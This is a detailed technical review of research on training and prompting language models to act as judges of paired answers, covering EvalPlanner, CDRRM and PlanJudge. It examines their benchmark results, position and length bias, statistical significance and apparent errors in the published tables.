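The pairs in step 6 have a feature that matters for the role of the plan. Suppose the judge carries out plan z four times with the answers in one order and gets three verdicts right. That gives three training pairs, each with the wrong execution on one side and a right one on the other. Under the paper's formula, both sides share plan z. DPO depends only on how the difference between their log-probabilities changes during training, and the plan drops out of that difference:

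log P(z, right execution) − log P(z, wrong execution) = log P(right execution | z) − log P(wrong execution | z)

DPO on such pairs teaches the judge to carry out a plan well, but doesn't directly teach it which plan to write. Saha and colleagues say the training improves both. However, if they built the pairs as the formula defines them, only the imitation in step 5 selects plans directly, and a plan qualifies there if it leads to at least one correct verdict.

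The first-round plans are written without access to the answers. But the finished judge receives the question and both answers in one prompt and writes its plan, execution and verdict in a single pass. It can therefore use the answers while planning, even though it learned from plans written without them. Like the prompt that Lukassen and colleagues used, this one asks for "depth" while telling the judge to ignore length.

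### More accurate verdicts

Saha and colleagues tested EvalPlanner on five benchmarks. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs of answers covering chat, safety and reasoning. PPE combines 10,200 human votes on chatbot answers with 12,700 pairs whose correctness a program can check. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a judge notices small errors regardless of the answers' style. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The researchers built FollowBenchEval themselves from 205 pairs in which only one answer meets every constraint in the question, such as a word limit.

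The table gives accuracy in per cent. The PPE scores come from *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later project by some of the same researchers.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-70B | With EvalPlanner | Llama-3.3-70B | With EvalPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0 | 93.9 | 85.4 | 93.8 |
| PPE | – | – | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| RM-Bench | 64.9 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 82.1 |
| JudgeBench | 50.3 | 50.9 | 48.6 | 56.6 |
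| FollowBenchEval | 44.4 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 65.4 |

EvalPlanner scored 93.9% on RewardBench after training on about 22,000 artificial pairs. Its closest competitors scored 93.4% with 84,000 pairs and 93.3% with 80,000, and another judge scored 92.7% with 680,000. The second round of DPO helped more than extra data did. One round on 5,000 pairs gave 92.3%, one round on all 22,000 gave 92.5%, and two rounds gave 93.9%.

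The gain on PPE came entirely from the pairs with checkable answers, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 70.2%. Training on pairs with an objectively better answer did not improve the judge's agreement with human votes, which fell slightly from 65.9% to 65.6%.

### How much the plan contributes

To compare types of plan, Saha and colleagues trained smaller-scale versions of the judge on 2,500 mathematics problems and tested them on RewardBench.

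| Version of Llama-3.1-70B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 |
| Trained to name the winner without a plan or reasoning | 86.2 |
| Plan is a list of criteria | 83.9 |
| Plan is a list of verification questions | 84.8 |
| Unconstrained plan, imitation only | 86.8 |
| Unconstrained plan, imitation and DPO | 90.5 |

The unconstrained plan beat the list of criteria by 2.9 points, and the list did no better than the untrained model. This supports the argument against fixed forms, although the open prompt also encourages the judge to write a reference answer. LLMBar had already shown that a judge's own answer can help as much as its criteria, and a worked solution is especially useful in mathematics. The unconstrained plan's advantage may therefore come from solving the problem first.

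Without DPO, a judge trained to write an unconstrained plan scored only 0.6 points higher than one trained to name a winner directly. DPO added another 3.7 points. Since the DPO pairs seem to train the judge more in carrying out plans than in writing them, much of the improvement may come from better reasoning about the answers. Testing this would have required a version with the same DPO training and no plan, which the researchers didn't include.

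Whitehouse and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same 22,000 pairs but trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct verdicts. They prompted one version to make a plan and then carry it out, and the other simply to think. The two versions' averages over six test scores were within 0.2 points of each other. The planning version did better by roughly eight pairs on JudgeBench and four on FollowBenchEval, but worse on RM-Bench.

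The version without a planning instruction still learned to write criteria and reference answers before comparing the responses. So the result shows only that a judge trained this way may not need an instruction to write criteria, not that criteria are useless.

### Position bias

The EvalPlanner paper gives no flip rates. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, it counts a verdict only if the judge is right with the answers in both orders, but this score mixes accuracy with consistency. In a flipped pair, one verdict is right and the other wrong, so for a judge that always names a winner:

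share right in both orders = average accuracy − ½ × flip rate

The 13.2-point gain on FollowBenchEval could come from a 13.2-point rise in accuracy with no change in the flip rate, or equally from a 26.4-point fall in the flip rate with no change in accuracy.

Whitehouse and colleagues measured flips directly, though only for an 8B version of EvalPlanner. The table compares this version with the untrained model and two versions of J1, the judge they trained with reinforcement learning. They rewarded one J1 version for each correct verdict and the other only when it was correct in both orders. The PPE columns cover the pairs with checkable answers.

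| 8B judge | PPE, flip rate (%) | PPE, right in both orders (%) | JudgeBench, flip rate (%) | JudgeBench, right in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner | 25.7 | 37.3 | 30.5 | 30.3 |
| J1, reward for each right verdict | 36.8 | 39.1 | 27.7 | 42.0 |
| J1, reward only if right in both orders | 28.7 | 43.9 | 26.0 | 45.4 |

EvalPlanner cut the small judge's flip rate on PPE by 18 points, but the judge's average accuracy fell from 54.4% to 52.7%, which is close to guessing.

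On JudgeBench, the untrained model was right 67.4% of the time with the two responses in one order and 42.3% with them in the other. EvalPlanner was right 38.2% and 62.8% of the time in the same two orders. The gap is almost as large but reversed, which suggests that training replaced a preference for one position with a preference for the other.

Judges can also become less sensitive to order without a separate planning step. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model with rewards for matching reference scores, and its flip rate fell from 22.9% to 15.5% on a different test set. EvalPlanner's training includes every pair in both orders, which may explain its lower flip rate better than the plan does.

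Whitehouse and colleagues also avoided the order problem by training an 8B judge to score one answer at a time. This judge gave the two answers equal scores on 9.4% of the PPE pairs and ranked them correctly on 53.8%, well above the figure for any pairwise judge in the table.

### Style against substance

RM-Bench provides the paper's best evidence on bias. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, each question comes with three correct and three incorrect answers. Each set has one concise answer, one detailed answer in plain text and one detailed answer with headings and other formatting. The judge compares every correct answer with every incorrect one. A comparison is "easy" if the correct answer is more elaborate in style, "normal" if the styles match and "hard" if the incorrect answer is more elaborate. When *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, which score answers during training, even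 the leading ones struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer.

A judge that ignores style should do about equally well on easy and hard comparisons, so the gap in a judge's performance between the two is a rough measure of bias.

| Judge | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.9 | 62.6 | 63.3 | 5.6 |
| With EvalPlanner | 81.7 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 0.6 |
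| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.5 | 66.3 | 64.8 | 12.7 |
| With EvalPlanner | 81.1 | 80.8 | 84.3 | −3.2 |

Both trained judges improved most when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. For Llama 3.3, accuracy rose by 19.5 points on these hard comparisons and by only 3.6 on easy ones. A general improvement in accuracy would not normally be so uneven, so the judge's bias toward elaborate answers probably weakened, and may have turned into a slight preference for plain ones. The test can't separate the effect of length from that of formatting, because the elaborate answers are also longer. It also doesn't show that the plan caused the improvement, because the paper has no RM-Bench score for a judge trained without one.

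The results on RewardBench and PPE show higher accuracy, but they do not show specifically whether bias fell. Saha and colleagues did not test self-preference or measure length bias separately.

### CDRRM: criteria from good and bad answers

More than a year after EvalPlanner appeared, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, trained a model to write rubrics by contrasting better and worse answers. They were responding to a different problem, that models tend to write too many criteria. Most examples in an existing rubric dataset had at least seven criteria, and randomly deleting a few before training lowered a judge's accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

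CDRRM uses a large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, to examine each answer and quote a passage as evidence for every strength or fault. The teacher then turns the differences between the answers into a rubric, a short list of things an answer must or must not do. The researchers keep the rubric only if a judge that uses it picks the known winner. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learns to write such rubrics from 3,000 examples, and a second copy of Qwen3-8B judges with them.

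| Qwen3-8B judge | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Rubric without the contrast step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| CDRRM rubric, untrained judge | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 |
| CDRRM rubric, trained judge | 92.0 | 85.8 | 83.2 |

RMB is a benchmark of helpful and harmless answers. On RM-Bench, the only test here that deals with style, a rubric without the contrast step added 0.3 points, while the CDRRM rubric added 11.4. Training the judge as well made little further difference on RM-Bench.

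Liu and colleagues say that their method reduces verbosity and position bias. Their evidence is mainly a few worked examples and RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the untrained judge with CDRRM rubrics scored 81.1%. But those comparisons vary the style of the answers, not their order, and the paper does not test whether swapping the order changes the verdict, so the claim about position bias has no direct support. The same judge scored 90.4% on the easy comparisons, 9.3 points higher than on the hard ones. The paper does not report separate easy and hard scores for the judge without a rubric, so it is unclear how much the gap shrank.

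Gaps can safely be compared only within each paper, so EvalPlanner's smaller gap doesn't show that it is less biased than CDRRM. Both papers tested the same outside judge, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, and its gap was 3.2 points in the EvalPlanner paper and 29.1 in the CDRRM paper. Differences in how the two teams ran RM-Bench must have a large effect on the gap.

CDRRM's rubric writer also sees both answers. In one example, an elaborate answer breaks off mid-sentence. The judge without a rubric praises it as comprehensive, but CDRRM writes a rule that the answer must be complete, and the short answer wins. A writer that saw only the question would probably not think of that rule. In another example, the question is whether JavaScript is a front-end or back-end language, and the rubric requires "a clear conclusion", though the question didn't ask for one. The rubric writer has learned to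 produce rules that separate winners from losers, so it may pick a winner first and then write rules to match. If so, a judge that follows those rules would be repeating a trained model's verdict, even though the judge itself is untrained.

### What training adds to a prompt, and what it costs

Neither paper fully answers whether trained planning beats prompted planning. EvalPlanner starts from a planning prompt and an execution prompt that work on any capable model, but the researchers didn't report how accurate the untrained Llama was with those prompts. They compared the trained judge with the untrained Llama using an ordinary judging prompt, so the gain of about 10 points on RewardBench includes any gain from the planning and execution prompts alone.

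Training is also much more work. With 40 chains for each of about 21,700 questions, EvalPlanner's data took roughly 870,000 executions, most of them by a 70B model, followed by three rounds of training. CDRRM takes far less work to train, and cutting its training examples from 3,000 to 1,000 lowered its average score only from 85.8% to 85.6%. But it still needs a very large teacher model and pairs with known winners, and each verdict takes two model calls. Both methods also require access to a model's weights, while anyone can add a plan to a prompt for a closed model and edit it the same day.

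Better general models can also outperform a specialised judge. In Whitehouse and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with no special training as a judge, beat the 70B EvalPlanner on every benchmark except RewardBench. On JudgeBench, R1 scored 68.9% and EvalPlanner scored 56.6%. R1 is almost ten times larger, and a 70B Llama trained to imitate its reasoning scored only 46.0%, so EvalPlanner's training did help at a given size. A developer who can call a stronger model needs planning to work as a prompt, which is how PlanJudge later used it.

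## PlanJudge: hand-written, self-written and combined plans compared

PlanJudge adds an evaluation plan to the judge's prompt without changing the model. *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares hand-written, self-written and combined plans on the same judges and the same pairs of answers, so it is the most direct comparison of who should write the criteria.

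Combined plans did best by a wide margin. On BiasBench, which has 80 pairs, each with an attractive wrong answer, they cut DeepSeek-R1's errors from 28 to 2. Plans that the judge wrote alone helped two of the four judges on that test, made no difference to the third and may have hurt the fourth. The combined plans may have worked because of their criteria, but a reference answer, an instruction to ignore length or a hint about the kind of trap in each pair may also have helped.

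The researchers released the paper in January 2026. In May, Arase Lab (2026), one of the groups behind it, announced that a workshop at ACL, a major language technology conference, had accepted it.

### Reasoning models as judges

The study began as a comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. Both models in a pair come from the same family, but only one reasons at length before it answers. The table gives their scores, in per cent, when they judged without a plan.

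| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Reversal rate | LLMBar (adversarial) | BiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 87.8 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 91.2 | 80.5 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3 | 60.4 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 82.5 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 91.1 | 79.8 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 89.9 | 74.0 | 95.7 | 59.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking (reasoning) | 92.0 | 83.9 | 97.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |
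| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 89.0 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 64.6 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking (reasoning) | 92.9 | 82.4 | 91.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

The reversal rate measures how well a judge follows grading instructions. Huang and colleagues started from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers on several qualities, and kept pairs in which answer A was better overall but answer B was better on one quality. In one pair, the user wants a Facebook headline for a house in Seattle. A short headline is better overall, but a chattier answer is rated higher for helpfulness. The judge first chooses which answer is better overall, then, in a separate prompt, chooses which is better on that one quality alone.

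reversal rate = pairs on which the judge picks A overall and B on the one quality ÷ pairs on which it picks A overall

All four reasoning models reversed more often than their ordinary partners. They were better at applying a criterion that conflicted with their general impression, and a judge needs that ability to follow a plan. In three of the four pairs, the reasoning model also did better when answers contained instructions aimed at the judge.

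BiasBench was the exception, because every reasoning model scored lower there than its partner. The gap was 13 pairs for DeepSeek and 12 for the older Qwen models, but only 3 and 4 for the two Qwen3 families, too small to mean much. Huang and colleagues think that reasoning judges work through a list of qualities and so give too much credit to long or detailed answers. That fits some of the results, such as the length pairs, where DeepSeek-R1 got 10 of 17 right and DeepSeek-V3 got 15. But R1's biggest relative drop was on pairs in which the wrong answer continues the user's text instead of following the instruction. R1 got 5 of those 12 right and V3 got 10, which a preference for detail doesn't obviously explain.

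The paper presents itself as the first systematic comparison of the two kinds of judge, although *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared their biases nine months earlier. Reasoning also does not make every bias worse. Li and colleagues, for example, found almost no position gap in reasoning models on exam questions.

### The prompts

Huang and colleagues tested plans on the first four judges in the table: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. They used the same execution prompt for every kind of plan, instructing the judge to carry out the plan step by step, use nothing else, and not let the order or length of the answers influence it.

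Each hand-written plan is a short paragraph for one type of problem. The paper prints the four for RewardBench, one per section of the benchmark. The plan for safety questions tells the judge to reward a refusal only if the request is really dangerous, and to reward a helpful answer if a harmless question merely sounds alarming. The plan for reasoning questions puts correctness ahead of code style and the length of the explanation.

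These plans also describe what winning and losing answers look like in that section. In the plan for ordinary chat questions, the better answer is comprehensive and detailed, while "the inferior response is typically brief". This describes the benchmark's answer key as much as it sets a standard of quality. It also conflicts with the execution prompt's instruction to ignore length.

When the judge writes its own plan, it may add a worked reference answer "whenever appropriate". The prompt that requests the plan doesn't include the answers being judged, so the plan is response-blind. This prompt is much like the one Saha and colleagues used for EvalPlanner.

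**Combined plans.** Huang and colleagues print the same prompt, word for word, for combined plans and self-written plans. It has a line headed "Evaluation Domain" with a slot for text about the section. Presumably the slot holds the hand-written paragraph in the combined version and something shorter, perhaps only the section's name, in the self-written version. If so, even the "self-written" plans may have started with a clue about the type of problem.

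A combined plan is response-blind only in a narrow sense. The judge writes the plan before seeing the two answers, but the people who wrote the judge's guidance knew what good and bad answers in that section tend to look like.

### What BiasBench contains

BiasBench comes from *OffsetBias* (2024), which trained judges on data meant to reduce their bias. Each of BiasBench's six categories tests for a different bias. The examples in the table are invented.

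| Category | Pairs | What makes the wrong answer attractive | Example of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | It is longer | Asked for one sentence about bees, it gives three paragraphs. |
| Concreteness | 14 | It has exact figures, names or technical terms | Asked to explain rust to a small child, it lists chemical formulas. |
| Content continuation | 12 | It carries on from the user's text | Asked to correct the spelling in the opening of a story, it writes the next scene. |
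| Empty reference | 13 | It responds to material that isn't there | Asked to summarize an article that the user forgot to attach, it summarizes an imaginary one. |
| Familiar knowledge | 12 | It gives a well-known fact or saying | Asked for a new ending to "The early bird...", it writes "catches the worm". |
| Nested instruction | 12 | It responds to a question inside the text | Asked to translate "What is the capital of Peru?" into French, it answers "Lima". |

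The score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the right answer. As with LLMBar, it measures how well a judge avoids wrong answers that look good. *OffsetBias* reports scores of 86.9% for GPT-4o and 45.0% for GPT-3.5, which is worse than guessing. On the length pairs, GPT-3.5 scored only 20.6%.

The claim that PlanJudge reduces bias doesn't extend to position bias, because no category tests it. *OffsetBias* counts 160 verdicts, probably because judges saw each of the 80 pairs in both orders. The PlanJudge scores fit a single verdict per pair, so they can't show whether a verdict would stay the same if the two responses were swapped. Huang and colleagues list consistency as a topic for future studies.

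### Results on BiasBench

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals are calculated from the number of pairs using Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples and for scores near 100%.

| Judge | No plan | Hand-written | Self-written | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3 (71–88) | 92.1 (84–96) | 81.3 (71–88) | 98.8 (93–100) |
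| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0 (54–75) | 75.0 (65–83) | 81.3 (71–88) | 97.5 (91–99) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5 (73–89) | 87.5 (78–93) | 75.0 (65–83) | 93.6 (86–97) |
| QwQ-32B | 67.5 (57–77) | 82.5 (73–89) | 83.8 (74–90) | 95.0 (88–98) |

Hand-written plans raised every judge's score by 5 to 15 points. Self-written plans added 16.25 points for each of the two reasoning models, raising them to the level DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B reached without a plan. Self-written plans did not change DeepSeek-V3's score and lowered Qwen2.5-32B's by 7.5 points. Combined plans added between 11 and 32.5 points.

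The reasoning models gained most from combined plans, but they also had the most errors to correct. Combined plans cut V3's errors from 15 to 1 and R1's from 28 to 2, a reduction of about 93% in both cases. This doesn't support the idea that reasoning models get more out of a plan because they follow instructions better.

Two of the scores aren't possible with 80 pairs. DeepSeek-V3's 92.11% with hand-written plans matches 70 of 76, and Qwen2.5-32B's 93.59% with combined plans matches 73 of 78. The program probably couldn't find a verdict in the judge's output for the missing pairs. If those pairs count as wrong, V3's gain from hand-written plans shrinks from 10.9 points to 6.3, and Qwen2.5-32B's gain from combined plans shrinks from 11.1 to 8.8.

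### How much 80 pairs can show

On a test of this size, one pair is worth 1.25 points. The separate confidence intervals are only a rough guide to whether a plan helped, because the judge saw the same pairs each time. A better test looks only at the verdicts that changed. Suppose a plan fixes f wrong verdicts and spoils s right ones. If it made no real difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. When there are many changes, the test is

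z = (f − s) ÷ √(f + s)

and chance alone puts z above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. When there are few changes, it is better to work out the coin-toss probability exactly.

Huang and colleagues give totals, which show how many more verdicts the plans fixed than spoiled, but not how many they fixed or spoiled separately. Whether a gain is statistically significant can depend on those separate counts. With hand-written plans, DeepSeek-R1 got 8 more pairs right. If the plans fixed 10 verdicts and spoiled 2, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 3.9% of the time, which meets the usual 5% threshold. If they fixed 11 and spoiled 3, the figure is 5.7%, which does not.

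Some conclusions hold regardless of which individual verdicts changed. Combined plans left so few errors that they can't have turned many correct verdicts into wrong ones. With missing verdicts counted as wrong, they beat self-written plans for all four judges at the 5% level, even in the least favourable case. They also clearly beat having no plan for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The result for Qwen2.5-32B is less certain. With combined plans, it made mistakes in two categories where it had made none without a plan, so at least two correct verdicts became wrong. If missing verdicts are again counted as wrong, the lowest possible p-value for this comparison is 0.065.

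The two reasoning models' gains from self-written plans are very likely real, since each would pass the test unless the plans also turned more than a dozen right verdicts wrong. Qwen2.5-32B's loss of six pairs with its own plans would pass only if those plans corrected no wrong verdicts. Its gain of four pairs from hand-written plans can't pass, however the changed verdicts split between corrections and new errors. Self-written plans may therefore make some judges worse, but it would take a larger study to find out.

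The four judges also evaluated the same 80 pairs, so their results aren't independent. If a few of those pairs happen to suit a certain kind of plan, all four scores rise.

Bias tests this small are common. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, used just 23 answers to test whether judges prefer padded lists. Tests of this size can reveal a very large effect, such as 26 more correct verdicts out of 80, but detecting small effects takes far more data. If a plan really corrects 10% of verdicts and makes another 5% wrong, an evaluator needs about 460 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

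### Length and the other categories

Huang and colleagues break the scores down by category only for combined plans. The table shows how many pairs each judge got right without a plan and then with one.

| Category (pairs) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (17) | 15 → 17 | 10 → 17 | 12 → 16 | 9 → 16 |
| Concreteness (14) | 13 → 14 | 10 → 14 | 14 → 13 | 11 → 13 |
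| Content continuation (12) | 10 → 12 | 5 → 12 | 11 → 12 | 8 → 12 |
| Empty reference (13) | 12 → 13 | 12 → 12 | 13 → 12 | 12 → 13 |
| Familiar knowledge (12) | 7 → 11 | 7 → 11 | 7 → 9 of 10 | 7 → 10 |
| Nested instruction (12) | 8 → 12 | 8 → 12 | 9 → 11 | 7 → 12 |

(For empty reference, the published scores of R1 and Qwen2.5-32B with a plan are 91.67%, which would be 11 of 12. Their overall scores only add up with 12 of 13.)

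On the length pairs, R1's accuracy rose from 59% to 100% with a plan, and QwQ's rose from 53% to 94%. Both gains are larger than chance would plausibly produce, even with only 17 pairs. The confidence intervals are still very wide, with R1's running from 36 to 78% without a plan and from 82 to 100% with one. Qwen2.5-32B got four more pairs right with a plan and V3 got two more, but those gains could easily be luck.

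The shorter answer is also always the right one in the length test, so a judge that had learned to dislike long answers would get full marks. Such a judge would be no less biased than before, and Lukassen and colleagues found that current models already mark down padded good answers. To distinguish a fair judge from one that overcorrects, BiasBench would need matching pairs in which the longer answer is better.

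RewardBench's chat questions are a partial substitute because the losing answer there is usually the shorter one, judging by the hand-written plan. With combined plans, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on these questions rose from 90.5% to 94.1%, while R1's fell from 95.5% to 94.7%, a difference of three pairs. Neither judge seems to have become biased against long answers in general. However, this is a weak check because the plan for those questions told the judges that detailed answers win.

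### LLMBar and the pairs that got worse

BiasBench is small, and a plan that helps there could worsen results on other benchmarks. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the same plans on LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs and on RewardBench. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Judge | No plan | Hand-written | Self-written | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | DeepSeek-V3 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 86.8 |
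| LLMBar | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0 | 79.3 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| LLMBar | Qwen2.5-32B | 67.7 | 66.8 | 71.2 | 75.5 |
| LLMBar | QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| RewardBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench | DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| RewardBench | Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| RewardBench | QwQ-32B | 91.0 | 90.3 | 93.0 | 93.1 |

Combined plans came first in every row, though QwQ-32B did almost as well with self-written plans. Self-written plans beat hand-written ones for all four judges on both benchmarks, but sometimes only slightly. On BiasBench, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B had done better with hand-written plans.

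Hand-written plans barely changed the LLMBar scores, although in 2023 three general rules had raised GPT-4's accuracy on the same pairs by 7.7 points. One possible reason for the difference is that Huang and colleagues mainly used each benchmark's default prompt as the baseline. If their LLMBar prompt already contained those rules, a hand-written plan had less to add.

The published table swaps the LLMBar Manual and Neighbor scores for combined plans. It lists DeepSeek-V3 at 85.07% on Manual and 89.13% on Neighbor, but Manual has 46 pairs, and no whole number out of 46 gives 85.07%. Switching the scores resolves this, because 41 of Manual's 46 pairs is 89.13% and 114 of Neighbor's 134 is 85.07%. The same correction works for the other three judges, and the corrected counts add up to the published totals. The rows without a plan are labeled correctly.

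| Subset (pairs) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor (134) | 102 → 114 | 94 → 119 | 85 → 97 | 94 → 108 |
| GPTInst (92) | 74 → 87 | 83 → 80 | 67 → 74 | 79 → 83 |
| GPTOut (47) | 39 → 35 | 38 → 37 | 34 → 32 | 42 → 35 |
| Manual (46) | 29 → 41 | 37 → 39 | 30 → 38 | 38 → 39 |
| All (319) | 244 → 277 | 252 → 275 | 216 → 241 | 253 → 265 |

DeepSeek-R1 gained 4 points on Manual and 19 on Neighbor, although the printed figures suggest gains of 8 and 15. In Neighbor, the wrong answer usually responds to a similar but different request, and a plan written from the actual request is well suited to catching this mismatch.

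On GPTOut, where the wrong answer only appears to fulfil the request, all four judges got worse. Most of the drops are tiny, and only QwQ's loss of seven pairs could be statistically significant on its own. But Zeng and colleagues also saw a decline in five of their six judges, so nine of ten judges have now done worse on these 47 pairs after writing criteria or a plan. Because all ten judged the same pairs, a handful of odd examples may explain the pattern. Even so, a combined plan with human guidance and room for a reference answer did not prevent the decline.

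### RewardBench, with the columns put right

In the published RewardBench breakdown, DeepSeek-R1 appears to fall from 94.8% to 87.7% on reasoning questions when it uses a combined plan, and to rise from 87.7% to 97.9% on safety. The plan's advice about refusals may have helped, while planning may have made it harder to check mathematics and code.

The labels are wrong here too. RewardBench has 1,431 reasoning pairs and 740 safety pairs. DeepSeek-V3's printed scores with a plan, 90.54% on reasoning and 96.79% on safety, would give an overall accuracy of 91.6%, but the published figure is 93.07%. If the two columns are swapped, V3 got 1,385 reasoning pairs and 670 safety pairs right, and its overall accuracy matches the published figure. The swap also makes the other three judges' scores match their published totals. The two DeepSeek rows without a plan match their totals as printed.

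| Section | DeepSeek-V3, no plan | DeepSeek-V3, combined | DeepSeek-R1, no plan | DeepSeek-R1, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 85.1 | 84.6 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| Safety | 86.4 | 90.5 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 92.7 | 96.8 | 94.8 | 97.9 |

So R1 improved on reasoning and stayed the same on safety. Of the roughly 100 extra pairs that V3 got right, about 58 were on reasoning and 31 on safety. The two Qwen models' scores without a plan don't add up under either labelling, so their changes by section are unknown.

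The correction also changes the likely explanation. The hand-written advice on safety can't explain most of the improvement, because the biggest gains were in mathematics and code. A plan for such a question can include a worked solution, which the judge can check the answers against. The results by type of plan fit this explanation. Hand-written plans, which can't contain a solution to a particular problem, raised no judge's RewardBench score, and V3 judged about 41 fewer pairs correctly with them. V3 and QwQ-32B gained 2 points or more when they wrote the plan themselves.

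These figures also help show the effect of planning prompts without training, which the EvalPlanner study did not measure. With a planning prompt nearly identical to EvalPlanner's and no training, the four judges' RewardBench scores changed by −0.2 to +2.5 points. EvalPlanner's training and prompts together added about 10 points to a 70B Llama model's score. The comparison is loose, since the four judges started at around 90% and had less room to improve, but it suggests that most of EvalPlanner's gain came from training.

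### What else could explain the gain

PlanJudge attributes the improvement to "explicit and granular evaluation criteria." The results are consistent with that explanation, but a judge with a combined plan differs from a judge without one in several other ways.

The execution prompt includes an instruction to ignore length, but the baseline prompt for BiasBench may not have. Huang and colleagues don't print that baseline prompt, and the general judging prompt they do print, from the HelpSteer2 test, lacks the instruction. Such instructions can matter, since in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* a better system prompt alone cut bias by up to 19%.

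The instruction can't explain the differences between the plans, though, because every plan came with the same execution prompt. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B received the instruction with their self-written plans and did no better on BiasBench than without a plan. The instruction could still explain part of the two reasoning models' gains from self-written plans.

Writing a reference answer before judging gives a judge an advantage that doesn't depend on criteria. In the invented translation example from BiasBench, a reference answer in French makes it immediately obvious that "Lima" is wrong, whatever else is in the plan. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4's own answer helped it slightly more than its own criteria did. But the self-written plans could include a reference answer too, so this explains the advantage of combined plans only if the human guidance led to better reference answers,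 or to more of them.

The most worrying possibility for BiasBench is that the plans hinted at the trap in each pair. Huang and colleagues wrote plans for different types of problem, and the RewardBench plans tell the judge how winners and losers differ in each section. The BiasBench plans aren't in the paper. If they follow the same model, a judge facing a pair that tests length bias may have read that the worse answer in this group tends to be longer. A score of 98.8% would then be weak evidence of how the judge would do on a pair without being told which bias it tests.

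There is some evidence against this reading. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 75% with the hand-written plans alone, and a plan that gave the answer away should have done better. On RewardBench, where anyone can read the descriptions of winners, hand-written plans didn't raise accuracy at all. Perhaps the hint helps only when the judge turns it into a specific check for the question at hand. For a translation task, the judge could turn general advice to beware of questions inside the text into "the answer must be a French question, not the name of a city". That would be a real benefit of combining human and model planning, but someone would still have to know which trap to warn about.

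The extra reasoning that planning adds before the verdict seems the least likely cause of the gains, because R1 and QwQ already write long chains of reasoning and they gained the most.

A few additional runs would separate these causes.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the execution prompt | Use the same prompt with the plan removed | Accuracy rises well above the baseline |
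| Reference answer | Compare criteria alone, a reference answer alone, and both | The reference answer alone does almost as well as both |
| Hint about the trap | Use one general plan for all 80 pairs, by someone who hasn't seen the benchmark | Combined plans lose most of their lead over self-written ones |
| Extra text | Have the judge write notes of equal length about the question, without criteria | The notes help as much as a plan |
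| Dislike of long answers | Add pairs in which the longer answer is better | Accuracy falls on the new pairs |

Each run should show every pair in both orders, which would add the missing measure of position bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) offers a broader set of test cases covering 12 types of bias, including length and position.

The single general plan matters most to anyone who wants to use the method. A developer comparing two chatbots doesn't know which pairs contain a padded answer or an imaginary article, so the human guidance has to work for all of them. The developer's judge will also be newer than these four, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The Qwen3 reasoning models, from later in 2025, trailed their ordinary counterparts on BiasBench by only three or four pairs, and Huang and colleagues didn't try PlanJudge on them.

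## RubricBench and GER-Eval: how good are the criteria a model writes?

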